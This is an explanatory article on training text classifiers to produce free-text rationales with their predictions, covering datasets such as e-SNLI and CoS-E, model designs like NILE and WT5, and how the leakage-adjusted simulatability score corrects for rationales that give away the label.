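# Training classifiers to explain their decisions in words, and optimising the explanations for simulatability

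## What is a free-text rationale, and when does it make a model simulatable?

A text classifier is a program that reads a passage and assigns it one label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and they return the label without a reason, so researchers have trained classifiers to write a sentence or two of explanation with each label. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a survey of 65 datasets of textual explanations, calls this a free-text explanation: a justification in ordinary language that can use words not found in the input. "Free-text rationale" and "natural language explanation" are other names for the same thing.

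One purpose of a rationale is to help readers predict the classifier's output. A classifier is simulatable to the extent that an observer can predict its outputs, whether or not those outputs are correct.

Much of this work began with a task called natural language inference. The input is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the classifier decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (the label for an open case is "neutral"). The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, SNLI, holds about 570,000 such pairs. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, had crowd workers explain the label of every pair. One of the pairs looks like this:

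| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| First sentence (premise) | An adult dressed in black holds a stick. |
| Second sentence (hypothesis) | An adult is walking away, empty-handed. |
| Correct label | contradiction |
| Explanation by highlighting | "holds a stick" in the premise, "empty-handed" in the hypothesis |
| Free-text rationale | Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed. |

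The free-text rationale comes from the dataset, and the highlighting is one of several reasonable choices. A highlight is a subset of the input's words, ideally a short one that is enough to support the label on its own. Here the highlighted words are the right ones, but the reader still has to infer that holding a stick occupies a hand, which the free-text rationale states explicitly.

For some pairs, the missing link makes the highlight ambiguous. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a highlight consisting of "person", "woman", "mountain" and "outdoors". A reader can't tell from those four words whether the model has learned that a woman is a person or that a person is a woman, or even which words it paired. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, conclude that highlights necessarily fall short on tasks that require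 commonsense reasoning. Free text is more expressive, but a generated sentence can assert anything, whereas a highlight can only point at words that the classifier received.

The SNLI pairs are still used, although they look easy by present standards. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) includes them in tests of whether another model can predict the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, from its written reasoning.

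### The task model, the explainer and the simulator

Three roles recur in this literature. The task model is the classifier whose predictions need explaining. The explainer writes the rationale, and it may be the task model itself or a separate model. The simulator, a person or another model, predicts the task model's output.

In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) describe the same structure and call the roles classifier, explainer and layperson. The explainer sends the layperson a message about the classifier's decision, and communication succeeds when the layperson predicts the classifier's label, whether or not that label is correct. Their messages were sets of words from the input rather than sentences, but the same rule for success applies to free text.

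In the stick example the rule seems to make no difference, because a simulator who simply solves the puzzle will match a classifier that outputs "contradiction". The rule matters when the task model is wrong. In another pair from Camburu and colleagues, three young men in hoods stand in a quiet street facing the camera, and the hypothesis is that three people wearing hoods pose for a picture. The correct label is entailment, but one of their classifiers output "neutral". Its rationale was roughly that standing in the middle of a street does not mean the men are posing. The researchers gave this rationale a correctness score of zero and observed that the network had left out the detail about facing the camera.

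The same rationale is very useful to a simulator. A careful reader who saw only the two sentences would wrongly guess that the model answered entailment. With the rationale, the reader would correctly guess neutral and also have a hint of why the model made the mistake. A rationale that argued well for entailment would have explained the sentences better but made the classifier's answer harder to predict.

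A simulation test also needs errors of this kind to be informative. The baseline classifier in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) labelled 88% of SNLI test pairs correctly, so a simulator that knew every correct answer but nothing about the classifier would match it 88% of the time. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) addressed this in its experiments on people by balancing the test items between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong, so that guessing the true label gave no advantage.

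### Simulatability

The usual reference for simulatability is Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), which proposes ways to test explanations on people without a full real-world application. In one task, forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and must reproduce the model's output, "regardless of the true output". Another task concerns counterfactuals, or how the output would change if the input changed.

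Forward simulation yields a simple measure. Write x for the input, e for the rationale and ŷ for the label that the task model produced. The simulator guesses ŷ twice, once from the input alone and once from the input and the rationale together, and the difference between the two accuracies is the simulatability gain:

gain = Acc(ŷ | x, e) − Acc(ŷ | x)

The subtraction matters because the simulator can often guess the output from the input. If every reader of the stick pair already expects "contradiction", even an excellent rationale has a gain of zero there, and a misleading one has a negative gain. Wiegreffe and colleagues scored the simulator against the correct label instead of ŷ, because their experiments added noise that often made the model's own predictions impossible to simulate. That variant measures how much a rationale helps with the task, and it matches simulatability only on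 inputs where the task model is right.

A rationale makes a model more simulatable when it gives the simulator information about the output that the input does not, and the simulator uses that information. Either condition can fail. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used large language models as simulators. They showed the simulators explained examples, then asked them to predict the task model's labels on new texts. On IMDB film reviews, the simulators gave the correct label almost every time, with or without explanations, which suggests that they were classifying the reviews themselves. Explanations helped most on a dataset of emotions with easily confused labels, such as anger and annoyance, where direct classification is harder. The study recommends over-sampling the task model's errors for the same reason that Hase and Bansal balanced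 theirs.

The definition doesn't require the model to behave well. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which applies simulatability to language models' explanations of themselves, gives the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". This policy is poor because it would block harmless questions and allow dangerous ones that avoid the word. An accurate statement of the rule is still a very good explanation, because anyone who reads it can predict where the model will fail.

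### Plausibility and faithfulness

Discussions of rationales tend to conflate simulatability with plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish the latter two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's prediction. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, arguing that any explanation simplifies the computation it describes and will deviate from it somewhere.

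The stick example shows how a rationale can be plausible without being faithful. In SNLI, words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in hypotheses that contradict their premises. Camburu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a network can reach 67% accuracy from the hypothesis alone. Suppose a classifier labels the stick pair "contradiction" because of a cue like these in the hypothesis, then produces the sentence about sticks and hands. That rationale is plausible, and even true of the two sentences, but it is unfaithful because the stick had no influence on the label. It would still help a simulator guess the output, so a gain in simulatability does not by itself establish faithfulness.

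Free-text rationales are especially prone to this problem because of how explainers learn to write them. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained on human explanations, in which plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. They warn that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, may take the explanation for the model's actual grounds. They also argue that people's opinions of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, since anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

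Plausibility is also an unreliable proxy for simulatability. Hase and Bansal ran simulation tests with 32 students on five explanation methods and asked them to rate the explanations. The ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped with counterfactual simulation. The methods produced explanations such as word weights and similar past cases rather than written rationales, so the result applies to free text only by analogy.

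### Why similarity to human explanations is a poor test

Early work on free-text rationales mostly scored them by comparing them with human-written ones. The standard measure was BLEU, a machine translation metric that counts the words and short phrases a generated text shares with one or more reference texts. BLEU takes little compute and needs no simulator.

Hase and colleagues point to a basic fault in using BLEU to score rationales against human references. Suppose the correct label is A and the model predicts B. The human reference argues for A, because the annotator was explaining the correct label. A rationale that also argues for A will share more phrases with the reference, and so score higher, than one that supports the model's prediction. In the case of the hooded men, BLEU would favour a sentence about facing the camera and posing, which would mislead a simulator. The measure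 works worst when the model is wrong, which is when an explanation is most needed.

BLEU can be misleading even when the model's label is right, because many different sentences can explain the same label. Camburu and colleagues compared one annotator's explanations with those of two others and got a BLEU score of 22.51. Their first model, scored against the same two references, got 22.40, so by this measure it explained labels about as well as a person. But when the researchers read its explanations for the 80 pairs it had labelled correctly among the first 100 test pairs, they judged only about 35% correct. They stopped relying on BLEU and graded explanations by hand. BLEU did rank two later models in the same order as hand grading, with scores of 24.14 and 27.58 for models whose explanations were about 50% and 64% correct.

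Larger comparisons also found that automatic text measures correlate weakly with human ratings. *e-ViL* (2021) collected human ratings for 3,566 generated explanations of decisions about images and text. The best automatic measures had a correlation of at most 0.293 with the ratings, and on one of the datasets BLEU had no statistically significant correlation. *WT5?!* (2020), a study of a text-generating model trained to explain its predictions, reports BLEU but acknowledges that it measures quality only loosely. Its main test asked five raters whether the explanation supported the predicted label. This question does concern the model's own output, but the raters could already see the label and did not have to predict it.

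The most direct evidence comes from Hase and colleagues, who compared BLEU with a simulation score for four ways of generating rationales on SNLI. The BLEU scores all fell between 19.4 and 20.9, while the scores on their leakage-adjusted measure of simulatability gain ranged from −15.8 to 6.7 percentage points. The spread was roughly ten points when they repeated the training with other random seeds, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but BLEU scores barely differed between rationales that helped the simulator and rationales that misled it.

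### Label leakage

The easiest way for a rationale to increase simulatability gain is to give away the predicted label, so that the simulator can guess it without looking at the input. This problem is called label leakage.

The human rationale for the stick pair leaks the label. A reader who sees only "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed" can infer that one sentence mentions a stick, that the other claims empty hands, and that the label is therefore contradiction. By contrast, the rationale "A person who holds a stick has something in their hand" would fit this pair and also a pair with the same premise and the hypothesis "An adult is holding something", where the label is entailment. A simulator would therefore have to read the two sentences as well to predict the label.

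A rationale can leak the label and still be good. The sentence about the stick leaks the label but gives a real reason for it. "The hypothesis contradicts the premise" gives no reason, yet it also leaks the label and would lead a simulator to the right one every time. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes leakage as restating or paraphrasing the label, and argues that an explanation should support an answer through some kind of mechanism. In practice, users also normally see the label next to the rationale, so a rationale that merely repeats the label adds nothing.

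Leakage is close to universal in e-SNLI. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict the label from the human explanation alone, and it was right 96.83% of the time. Hase and colleagues estimated a leakage rate of about 97% for the same dataset and about 85% for a set of explanations of commonsense questions. The e-SNLI instructions probably contributed, since they asked annotators for explanations that would make sense without the two sentences. An explainer trained on these explanations learns to leak, and a plain simulatability gain rewards it for doing so. Hase and colleagues therefore calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking rationales, then average the two.

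## How is a classifier trained to write a rationale with its prediction?

Researchers trained most early systems on rationales written by people. They collected a rationale for each labelled text, then trained a model to reproduce both the label and the rationale. Most of these rationales came from two datasets, e-SNLI and CoS-E, and the way crowd workers wrote them affected what the models learned.

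### The two datasets

Camburu and colleagues built e-SNLI with 6,325 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label, highlighted the words that mattered, and wrote an explanation using at least half of the highlighted words. For a contradiction, workers had to highlight words in both sentences, while for a neutral pair they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. Each training pair has one explanation, and each validation and test pair has three.

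Many workers used formulas, such as "just because" followed by the whole premise and "doesn't mean" followed by the whole hypothesis. The researchers searched the dataset for near matches to a list of these formulas and collected new explanations for the 11% that matched. They also graded a sample of 1,000 explanations by hand and estimated the final error rate at 9.62%. The rate was 19.55% for entailment, partly because workers often justified only one part of the hypothesis. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that e-SNLI explanations still largely follow templates that differ by label, so the form of a sentence can reveal the label regardless of its content.

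*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced the other dataset, Common Sense Explanations (CoS-E), which adds explanations to the multiple-choice questions in CommonsenseQA. One question is about what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The worker's explanation was "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." The label is one of the answer choices, so the possible labels change with every question. Version 1.0 has three choices per question and explanations for 7,610 training and 950 development questions. Version 1.11 has five choices per question and explanations for 9,741 training and 1,221 development questions. Only one worker explained each question.

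CoS-E is much noisier than e-SNLI. In the later version, which Hase and colleagues call 1.1, about 20% of the explanations belong to a small set of repeated texts that have nothing to do with the question. *WT5?!* gives an example in which the question is why a girl won't kiss boys, the answer is "cooties", and the explanation is "american horror comedy film directed". Its raters found that only 16% of the CoS-E explanations they saw supported the answer, compared with 78% for e-SNLI. *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (2023) also cites a finding that people preferred the explanations in another dataset, ECQA. Hase and colleagues used version 1.0 to avoid the repeated texts, but that version has faults too. When Rajani and colleagues showed people an explanation without its question, they picked the right answer only 52% of the time.

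### Four ways to combine a label and a rationale

Hase and colleagues used two design choices to classify systems that explain their predictions. The first is whether the system generates the rationale from the input alone, which they call reasoning mode, or from the input and a given label, which they call rationalising mode. The second is whether the rationale is used to predict the label. In a serial-task design, the task model takes the rationale as input when it predicts the label. In a multi-task design, a single model learns both to label and to explain, and it doesn't use the rationale to predict the label.

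| Design | The explainer reads | The task model reads | Related earlier or concurrent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-RE (serial-task, reasoning) | the input | the input and one rationale | CAGE |
| ST-RA (serial-task, rationalising) | the input and each possible label in turn | the input and one rationale per label | NILE (one version) |
| MT-RE (multi-task, reasoning) | the input | the input | none |
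| MT-RA (multi-task, rationalising) | the input and the predicted label | the input | Camburu and colleagues' first model, WT5 |

Hase and colleagues built all four designs from T5-Base, a 220-million-parameter model, to compare them fairly. T5-Base takes text as input and produces text as output, so it can write both labels and sentences.

The multi-task designs are the simplest. In MT-RE, the model receives the stick pair twice, each time with a different word in front to indicate the job. With one word it should output "contradiction", and with the other it should output the human rationale about the stick and the hands. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

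L_MT = α·L_task + (1 − α)·L_LM

L_task is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The language-modelling loss, L_LM, is small when the model gives the words of the human rationale a high probability. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the label counts. Hase and colleagues tuned α for task accuracy and chose 0.5 for both datasets. Camburu and colleagues had chosen 0.6 for an older network. They explain that a weight is necessary because the rationale loss adds up over every word and would otherwise far outweigh the loss for a single label.

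MT-RE does not force the label and the rationale to agree. For the hooded men, the model could output "neutral" as the label but write in its rationale that men who face a camera are posing. MT-RA addresses this by adding the predicted label to the explainer's input, so the model has to explain whichever label it predicted. For the stick pair, it first predicts "contradiction", then receives the pair again with that label and writes a rationale for it.

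ST-RE reverses the order, generating the rationale before the label. An explainer reads the stick pair and writes the sentence about hands, then a separate task model reads both the pair and the sentence and outputs "contradiction". The rationale can now influence the label, but the task model still receives the original pair and may ignore the rationale.

In ST-RA the explainer writes a rationale for every possible label. For the stick pair it might produce these (the contradiction rationale is the human one, and the others are made up for illustration):

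- Entailment: "An adult holding a stick is an adult walking away."
- Neutral: "An adult holding a stick is not necessarily walking away."
- Contradiction: "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

The task model then scores each label using the pair and that label's own rationale. Because each score comes from a different input text, the three need not add up to one, so Hase and colleagues renormalise them. Write aᵢ for a candidate label and sᵢ for the input combined with the rationale for that label:

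P(aᵢ) = p(aᵢ | sᵢ) / Σⱼ p(aⱼ | sⱼ)

Suppose the raw scores are 0.2 for entailment, 0.4 for neutral and 0.9 for contradiction. Dividing by their sum, 1.5, gives contradiction a final probability of 0.6. The system outputs the most probable label with its rationale. Training raises the final probability of the correct label, so the task model has to score that label's rationale above the others. Hase and colleagues found that the rationalising designs also scored higher on leakage-adjusted simulatability than their reasoning counterparts.

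### CAGE, NILE and WT5

Rajani and colleagues introduced CAGE, the original ST-RE system, together with CoS-E. They trained GPT, an early OpenAI language model, to generate an explanation from a question, its answer choices and the words "commonsense says". BERT, a Google model widely used for classification, then received the question, the explanation and an answer choice as input to predict the answer. In a second version, GPT received the answer before generating the explanation. With either version, people who saw only the explanation could guess the system's answer 42% of the time.

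Camburu and colleagues tested a stricter form of explaining first, in which the classifier saw only the generated rationale and not the two sentences. Kumar and Talukdar (2020) argue in *NILE* that even this does not guarantee that the rationale is the reason for the label. An explainer trained to justify the correct label has to work out that label before writing, and the form of its sentence then reveals the label. The classifier only has to recognise, for example, the wording typical of contradictions. On this view, the system is still choosing a label and justifying it afterwards.

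Kumar and Talukdar's NILE has three explainers, one per label, and a classifier that scores the three rationales they generate. Each explainer is a copy of GPT-2 trained only on e-SNLI pairs with its label. One version of the classifier takes only the rationales as input, and the main version also takes the sentence pair. Kumar and Talukdar noticed that the main version could use a rationale's form to identify the label it supported, then classify the pair directly without using the rationale's content. To prevent this, they added training examples in which the classifier had to score the genuine rationale above rationales for the same label taken from other pairs.

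Kumar and Talukdar tested the effect of the extra training examples by replacing each rationale with a random one for the same label, which kept the form but made the content no longer fit the pair. Without the extra examples, one version's accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%, so it had barely been using the content. With them, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 35.3%, close to chance for three labels. This is good evidence that NILE's label depends on what the rationales say. It doesn't show why the classifier scores one rationale higher than another, and Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that other biases could remain.

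*WT5?!* instead simplified the training. Its model, WT5, is a version of T5 that writes the label and the rationale as one piece of text. If the input begins with "explain", the target output for the stick pair is "contradiction explanation:" followed by the human-written sentence. Without that word, the target is the label alone. Because WT5 writes the rationale after the label, the rationale can depend on the label, which makes WT5 similar to MT-RA.

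This format let the researchers mix explained and unexplained examples freely. When they kept only 100 explanations for e-SNLI, the 11-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed roughly constant and its BLEU score still beat the previous best. They also trained it on explained e-SNLI pairs and unexplained pairs from MNLI, a similar dataset that covers more kinds of text. Raters judged 82% of its explanations for MNLI correct. A pretrained model evidently needs few examples to learn what an explanation looks like. The researchers warn, however, that nothing in the method guarantees a faithful explanation.

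### What changed with large language models

Large language models can often produce a rationale from a prompt alone, and a user can change the instruction to put the rationale before or after the answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes its reasoning first, so the answer can depend on it, as in the serial reasoning design. In post-hoc prompting, the model answers first and then explains, as in rationalising mode. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes the best position for the rationale during training as unsettled.

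Researchers who still train a model need much less explanation data. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025) fine-tunes a model, which means further training one that has already learned from a large body of general text. It uses a selected set of explained examples per label, then tests the model's labels and explanations on datasets the model has never seen.

Language models now also do much of the rationale writing that crowd workers used to do. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) describes a common method, which is to generate a rationale for every labelled example and then train a model to output the rationale followed by the label. *GLoC-EHR* (2026), a system that makes predictions from health records, uses about 2,500 rationales from a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model. The large model was given each patient's true outcome before it wrote the rationale. A smaller model then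 learned to reproduce the rationale and the answer without being given the outcome, so it was trained to reason towards an answer using text written to justify a known one. The paper notes that these rationales are not independent evidence of what caused the outcome.

Prompting alone can be much worse than training on specialised labels. On a contract dataset discussed below, GPT-4.1 mini with chain-of-thought prompting scored 0.743, while a 4-billion-parameter model trained on labels scored 0.847. Much stronger models than GPT-4.1 mini are now available, so the gap may have narrowed.

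### Reason2Decide

Hasan, Bashier and colleagues (2025), in *Reason2Decide*, trained T5 models to label notes from nurses on an Alberta telephone health line with one of 12 recommendations, from home care to going to an emergency department immediately. In such models, the explainer is usually given the correct label during training, but in use it has to explain the model's own prediction, which may be wrong. The system builds on MT-RA and is designed to address this mismatch.

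Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns only to write rationales from the notes. In the second, it learns to label and explain together, with a loss of the same form as L_MT. During the first 5% of the second stage, the explainer always receives the correct label, and the weight on the label loss rises to 0.7, where it stays. Over roughly the next 60%, the researchers replace the correct label with the model's own prediction in a growing share of cases, up to 90%. This is called scheduled sampling.

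The method has a weakness if the rationales are meant to reveal the model's output, because the target rationale does not change when the model's label replaces the correct one. If the hooded men example were in the training data and the model predicted "neutral", it would receive "neutral" as the label and still have to reproduce a human sentence arguing for entailment. On its errors, the model therefore learns to disregard the label it is supposed to explain. Hasan and colleagues asked a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the rationales justified the predictions. Their largest model averaged 4.43, against 4.13 and 4.19 for two versions of an earlier method, Distilling Step-by-Step. But those averages combine correct and incorrect predictions, so they reveal little about how well the rationales justify the incorrect ones.

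The nurses' rationales list the guideline criteria they applied, such as an earache with moderate pain. For the full dataset, the researchers instead used rationales from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was given the note and the recommendation and had to suggest why the nurse chose it. In a smaller experiment, labelling scores were similar with nurses' rationales in the second stage (50.8) and with generated ones (50.1). The source still matters for explanation, because the generated rationales are guesses about the reasons for a decision, while the nurses' entries record those reasons.

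### eXTC

*Structured Prompt Optimization Meets Reinforcement Learning for Global and Local Interpretability* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents eXTC, a classifier that comes with a written rulebook and gives a rationale for each prediction. The paper tests it on three tasks: deciding whether a contract supports a statement, predicting from reviews whether a conference accepted a paper, and predicting from a discharge summary whether a patient would return to hospital.

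Training starts with no rules. GPT-4.1 mini applies the current rules to labelled texts, and other language-model calls revise them. If a rule gives the wrong label, the system adds an exception, and if no rule covers a case, it proposes a new one. A search then keeps a small set of rules that works well on held-out examples. One hospital rule predicts readmission when a patient leaves before biopsy results arrive and has a specialist appointment soon, with an exception when no disease has been confirmed.

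Next, GPT-4.1 mini reads the rulebook with each training text and writes its reasoning and a label. It gets up to four attempts, and the researchers keep the first with the correct label. They then train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the kept responses, so that it writes the reasoning and label without the rulebook. Training a small model on a larger one's outputs is called distillation.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward. The small model makes eight attempts at each text and earns +1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one. If all eight attempts agree, comparing them teaches the model nothing, so the researchers sample extra texts and keep a set with mixed results, balanced across labels.

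For a hospital patient with a pending biopsy, the trained model wrote in its reasoning that there was no sign of active cancer, and it correctly predicted no readmission. GPT-4.1 mini without the rulebook treated the biopsy as a sign of high risk and predicted incorrectly. A language-model judge compared explanations on this task with known risk factors and gave the final model 4.31 out of 5 and the prompted model 3.58. These scores measure how well the explanations agree with outside evidence about the patient. The reward in the last stage depends only on the label, so the model can be rewarded even if its rationale doesn't describe how it reached its answer.

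### Does writing rationales change accuracy?

Researchers had reasons to expect that training with rationales would either improve or reduce performance. Rationales carry information that labels lack, but learning to write them uses some of the model's capacity, and a bad rationale can cause errors in a task model that takes it as input. The results below compare training on labels alone with training that includes rationales. Macro-F1 averages performance over the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The table reports it on a scale of 0 to 100.

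| Study | Task | Measure | Labels only | With rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camburu and colleagues | SNLI, rationale after label | accuracy | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Camburu and colleagues | SNLI, label from rationale alone | accuracy | 84.0 | 81.6–81.7 |
| Rajani and colleagues | CommonsenseQA 1.0 | accuracy | 63.8 | 72.6 |
| Rajani and colleagues | CommonsenseQA 1.11 | accuracy | 56.7 | 55.7 |
| Kumar and Talukdar | SNLI | accuracy | 91.5 | 90.7–90.9 |
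| Hase and colleagues | SNLI, four designs | accuracy | 88.1 | 87.7–88.4 |
| Hase and colleagues | CommonsenseQA 1.0, four designs | accuracy | 68.8 | 66.7–69.3 |
| Hasan and colleagues | nurse triage, T5-Base | macro-F1 | 57.1 | 59.9 |
| Hasan and colleagues | PubMedQA (biomedical questions), T5-Base | macro-F1 | 57.3 | 58.1 |
| Zhou and colleagues | paper acceptance | macro-F1 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Zhou and colleagues | hospital readmission | macro-F1 | 63.0 | 65.2 |

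Hase and colleagues found no statistically significant change in accuracy for any of the four designs. The largest differences were drops of 0.47 points on SNLI and 2.10 points on CommonsenseQA. The SNLI result is fairly precise, but the CommonsenseQA figures have a margin of error of about three points either way, so the study could have missed a small gain or loss there.

The large early gain from CAGE looks fragile. Its classifier used output from a second pretrained model, GPT, which the baseline lacked, so the human explanations may not account for all of the gain. The gain also disappeared on the harder version of the questions, where Rajani and colleagues saw BERT miss correct answers that the generated explanation mentioned. Hase and colleagues built the same design from GPT-2 and BERT, and it reached 63.2% on version 1.0, compared with 67.9% for BERT alone.

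The 2025–2026 gains are small and seem to depend on the training method. On the triage notes, Distilling Step-by-Step, which also trains one model to label and explain, scored 53.3 or 54.5 with T5-Base, depending on how the researchers chose the final model, while label-only training scored 57.1. Removing scheduled sampling from Reason2Decide lowered its score to 57.3, which eliminated most of its advantage on this task. On a third dataset, with 82 test questions, its largest model did no better than label-only training. In eXTC, distillation alone scored lower than label-only training on all three tasks, and the model matched or beat label-only training only after reinforcement learning. The label-only model had no such stage, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of writing rationales from that of extra training on difficult cases.

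Other recent studies also found that results depend on the training method. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025) added human rationales to the training data of two classifiers for cancer pathology reports. Adding only the rationales that were sufficient to support the label improved both classifiers, but adding the full set did not meaningfully improve one of them. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) compared several ways of training on rationales and found that only one, called Align, consistently beat label-only training. Align has adjustable weights on the label and the rationale, much like α in the multi-task loss, and the study concludes that the label needs a large share of the weight.

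## How can a rationale be scored without rewarding it for giving away the answer?

Training a classifier to write rationales changes its accuracy little, so doing so is worthwhile mainly if the rationales explain the model. Simulatability gain is the natural way to score them, but it rewards rationales for giving away the label, which is called label leakage, and nearly all human-written rationales leak. Hase and colleagues designed leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) to correct for this, and other researchers have since proposed alternatives.

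### From simulator accuracy to LAS

The simplest score is the simulator's accuracy when it sees both the input and the rationale:

Acc(ŷ | x, e) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ | xᵢ, eᵢ]

N is the number of items. The term 1[ŷᵢ | xᵢ, eᵢ] equals 1 if the simulator correctly guesses the task model's output on item i from the input and the rationale, and 0 otherwise. This score has little room to separate good rationales from bad ones. Hase and colleagues' simulator reached 99.97% accuracy on SNLI with rationales from the MT-RA design, which explains a label after predicting it.

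A correct guess can have three causes: the input made the output obvious, the rationale gave the label away, or the content of the rationale told the simulator something useful about the output. Hase and colleagues want to measure only the effect of the content. They first remove the effect of the input by subtracting the guess that the simulator makes without the rationale:

1[ŷᵢ | xᵢ, eᵢ] − 1[ŷᵢ | xᵢ]

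This difference is +1 if the rationale turned a wrong guess into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 otherwise. Its average over all items is the simulatability gain.

The gain still includes the effect of leakage. A rationale can influence the simulator both through its content and by giving away the label, and Hase and colleagues separate these effects with a standard method from causal inference. They hold leakage fixed by comparing guesses only among items with the same leakage status, so that differences within each group should reflect content. To decide whether a rationale leaks, they hide the input and check whether the simulator can guess the output from the rationale alone:

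kᵢ = 1[ŷᵢ | eᵢ]

The n₁ items with kᵢ = 1 are leaking, and the n₀ items with kᵢ = 0 are non-leaking. LAS is the plain average of the gains in the two groups:

LAS₀ = (1/n₀) Σ (1[ŷᵢ | xᵢ, eᵢ] − 1[ŷᵢ | xᵢ]), summed over the non-leaking items

LAS₁ = (1/n₁) Σ (1[ŷᵢ | xᵢ, eᵢ] − 1[ŷᵢ | xᵢ]), summed over the leaking items

LAS = ½(LAS₀ + LAS₁)

The simulator has to guess the task model's output from the input alone, from the rationale alone, and from both together. Hase and colleagues trained one T5-Base model to do all three, randomly removing either the whole input or the whole rationale from some training examples. Without this step, the simulator relied too much on the rationales and guessed poorly when it had only the input. That would have made the input-only baseline too low and the gain from adding a rationale too large.

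The simulator's training mix gave examples with only a rationale a weight of 0.2 on SNLI. On CommonsenseQA, tuning reduced that weight to zero, so the leakage indicator there depends on predictions from the rationale alone, which the simulator was never trained to make.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier labels 100 texts and writes a rationale for each. These invented figures show how often a simulator guesses its output:

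| Group | Items | Correct from the input alone | Correct with the rationale | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 80 | 89 | 9/90 = 0.10 |
| Non-leaking | 10 | 7 | 4 | −3/10 = −0.30 |
| All | 100 | 87 | 93 | 0.06 |

The rationales raise the simulator's accuracy by 10 percentage points when they give the label away and lower it by 30 points when they don't. LAS is therefore ½(−0.30 + 0.10) = −0.10, or −10 percentage points, even though overall accuracy rises from 87% to 93%.

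Weighting the groups by size would undo the adjustment, since 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × (−0.30) = 0.06, which is the original gain. The weights therefore can't be proportional to group size, and equal weights are the simplest alternative, though it may seem unreasonable that they let ten items outweigh ninety.

However, the score becomes unstable when one group is small. In the example, each non-leaking item counts nine times as much as a leaking one. If the simulator, given the rationale, had guessed seven of the ten non-leaking items correctly instead of four, LAS would have been +0.05. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, point out that LAS is undefined if every rationale leaks, and that it can be high if all but one of them leak trivially. Readers can judge LAS much better if they also know each group's size and gain.

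Equal weighting also doesn't completely remove the reward for leakage. In the leaking group, the simulator can guess the label from the rationale alone, so adding the rationale to the input corrects most of its wrong guesses. LAS₁ is then positive even if the rationale only states the label.

The indicator is also imperfect. With three labels, a simulator that learns nothing from the rationales still guesses correctly about a third of the time, and those rationales count as leaking. A rationale that clearly points to the wrong label counts as non-leaking. For example, if the task model answers "neutral" for the hooded men but its rationale argues for entailment, the simulator will guess entailment from the rationale, and the item will join the non-leaking group. That group therefore includes both rationales that only make sense with the input and rationales that contradict the output, which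 tends to lower LAS₀.

Hase and colleagues tested the all-or-nothing definition of leakage by converting the simulator's confidence into a continuous leakage score and dividing the items into 2 to 100 groups. LAS typically changed by less than one point.

### How human and generated rationales scored

Hase and colleagues scored human rationales and the four designs from the previous section. Accuracy in the table is the simulator's accuracy when it is given both the input and the rationale. LAS is in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

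| Rationales | SNLI: accuracy | SNLI: LAS | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | CommonsenseQA: LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 98.36 | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 90.11 | 14.73 ± 3.84 |
| ST-RA | 99.84 | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 88.53 | 10.32 ± 3.39 |
| MT-RA | 99.97 | 4.34 ± 4.12 | 92.31 | −1.31 ± 4.04 |
| ST-RE | 93.87 | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 82.21 | 3.76 ± 1.83 |
| MT-RE | 93.72 | −15.83 ± 1.81 | 81.05 | −7.07 ± 3.59 |

The human rationales explain labels that people chose, so in that row the simulator is predicting people's answers, not a classifier's.

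The adjustment changes the ranking. On CommonsenseQA, MT-RA has the highest simulator accuracy, but its LAS is close to zero. ST-RA, which writes a rationale for every possible label and then chooses among them, has about the same LAS as human-written rationales on both datasets. Hase and colleagues stress that this shows only that the two kinds of rationale affect the simulator similarly, not that they are equally good in other ways.

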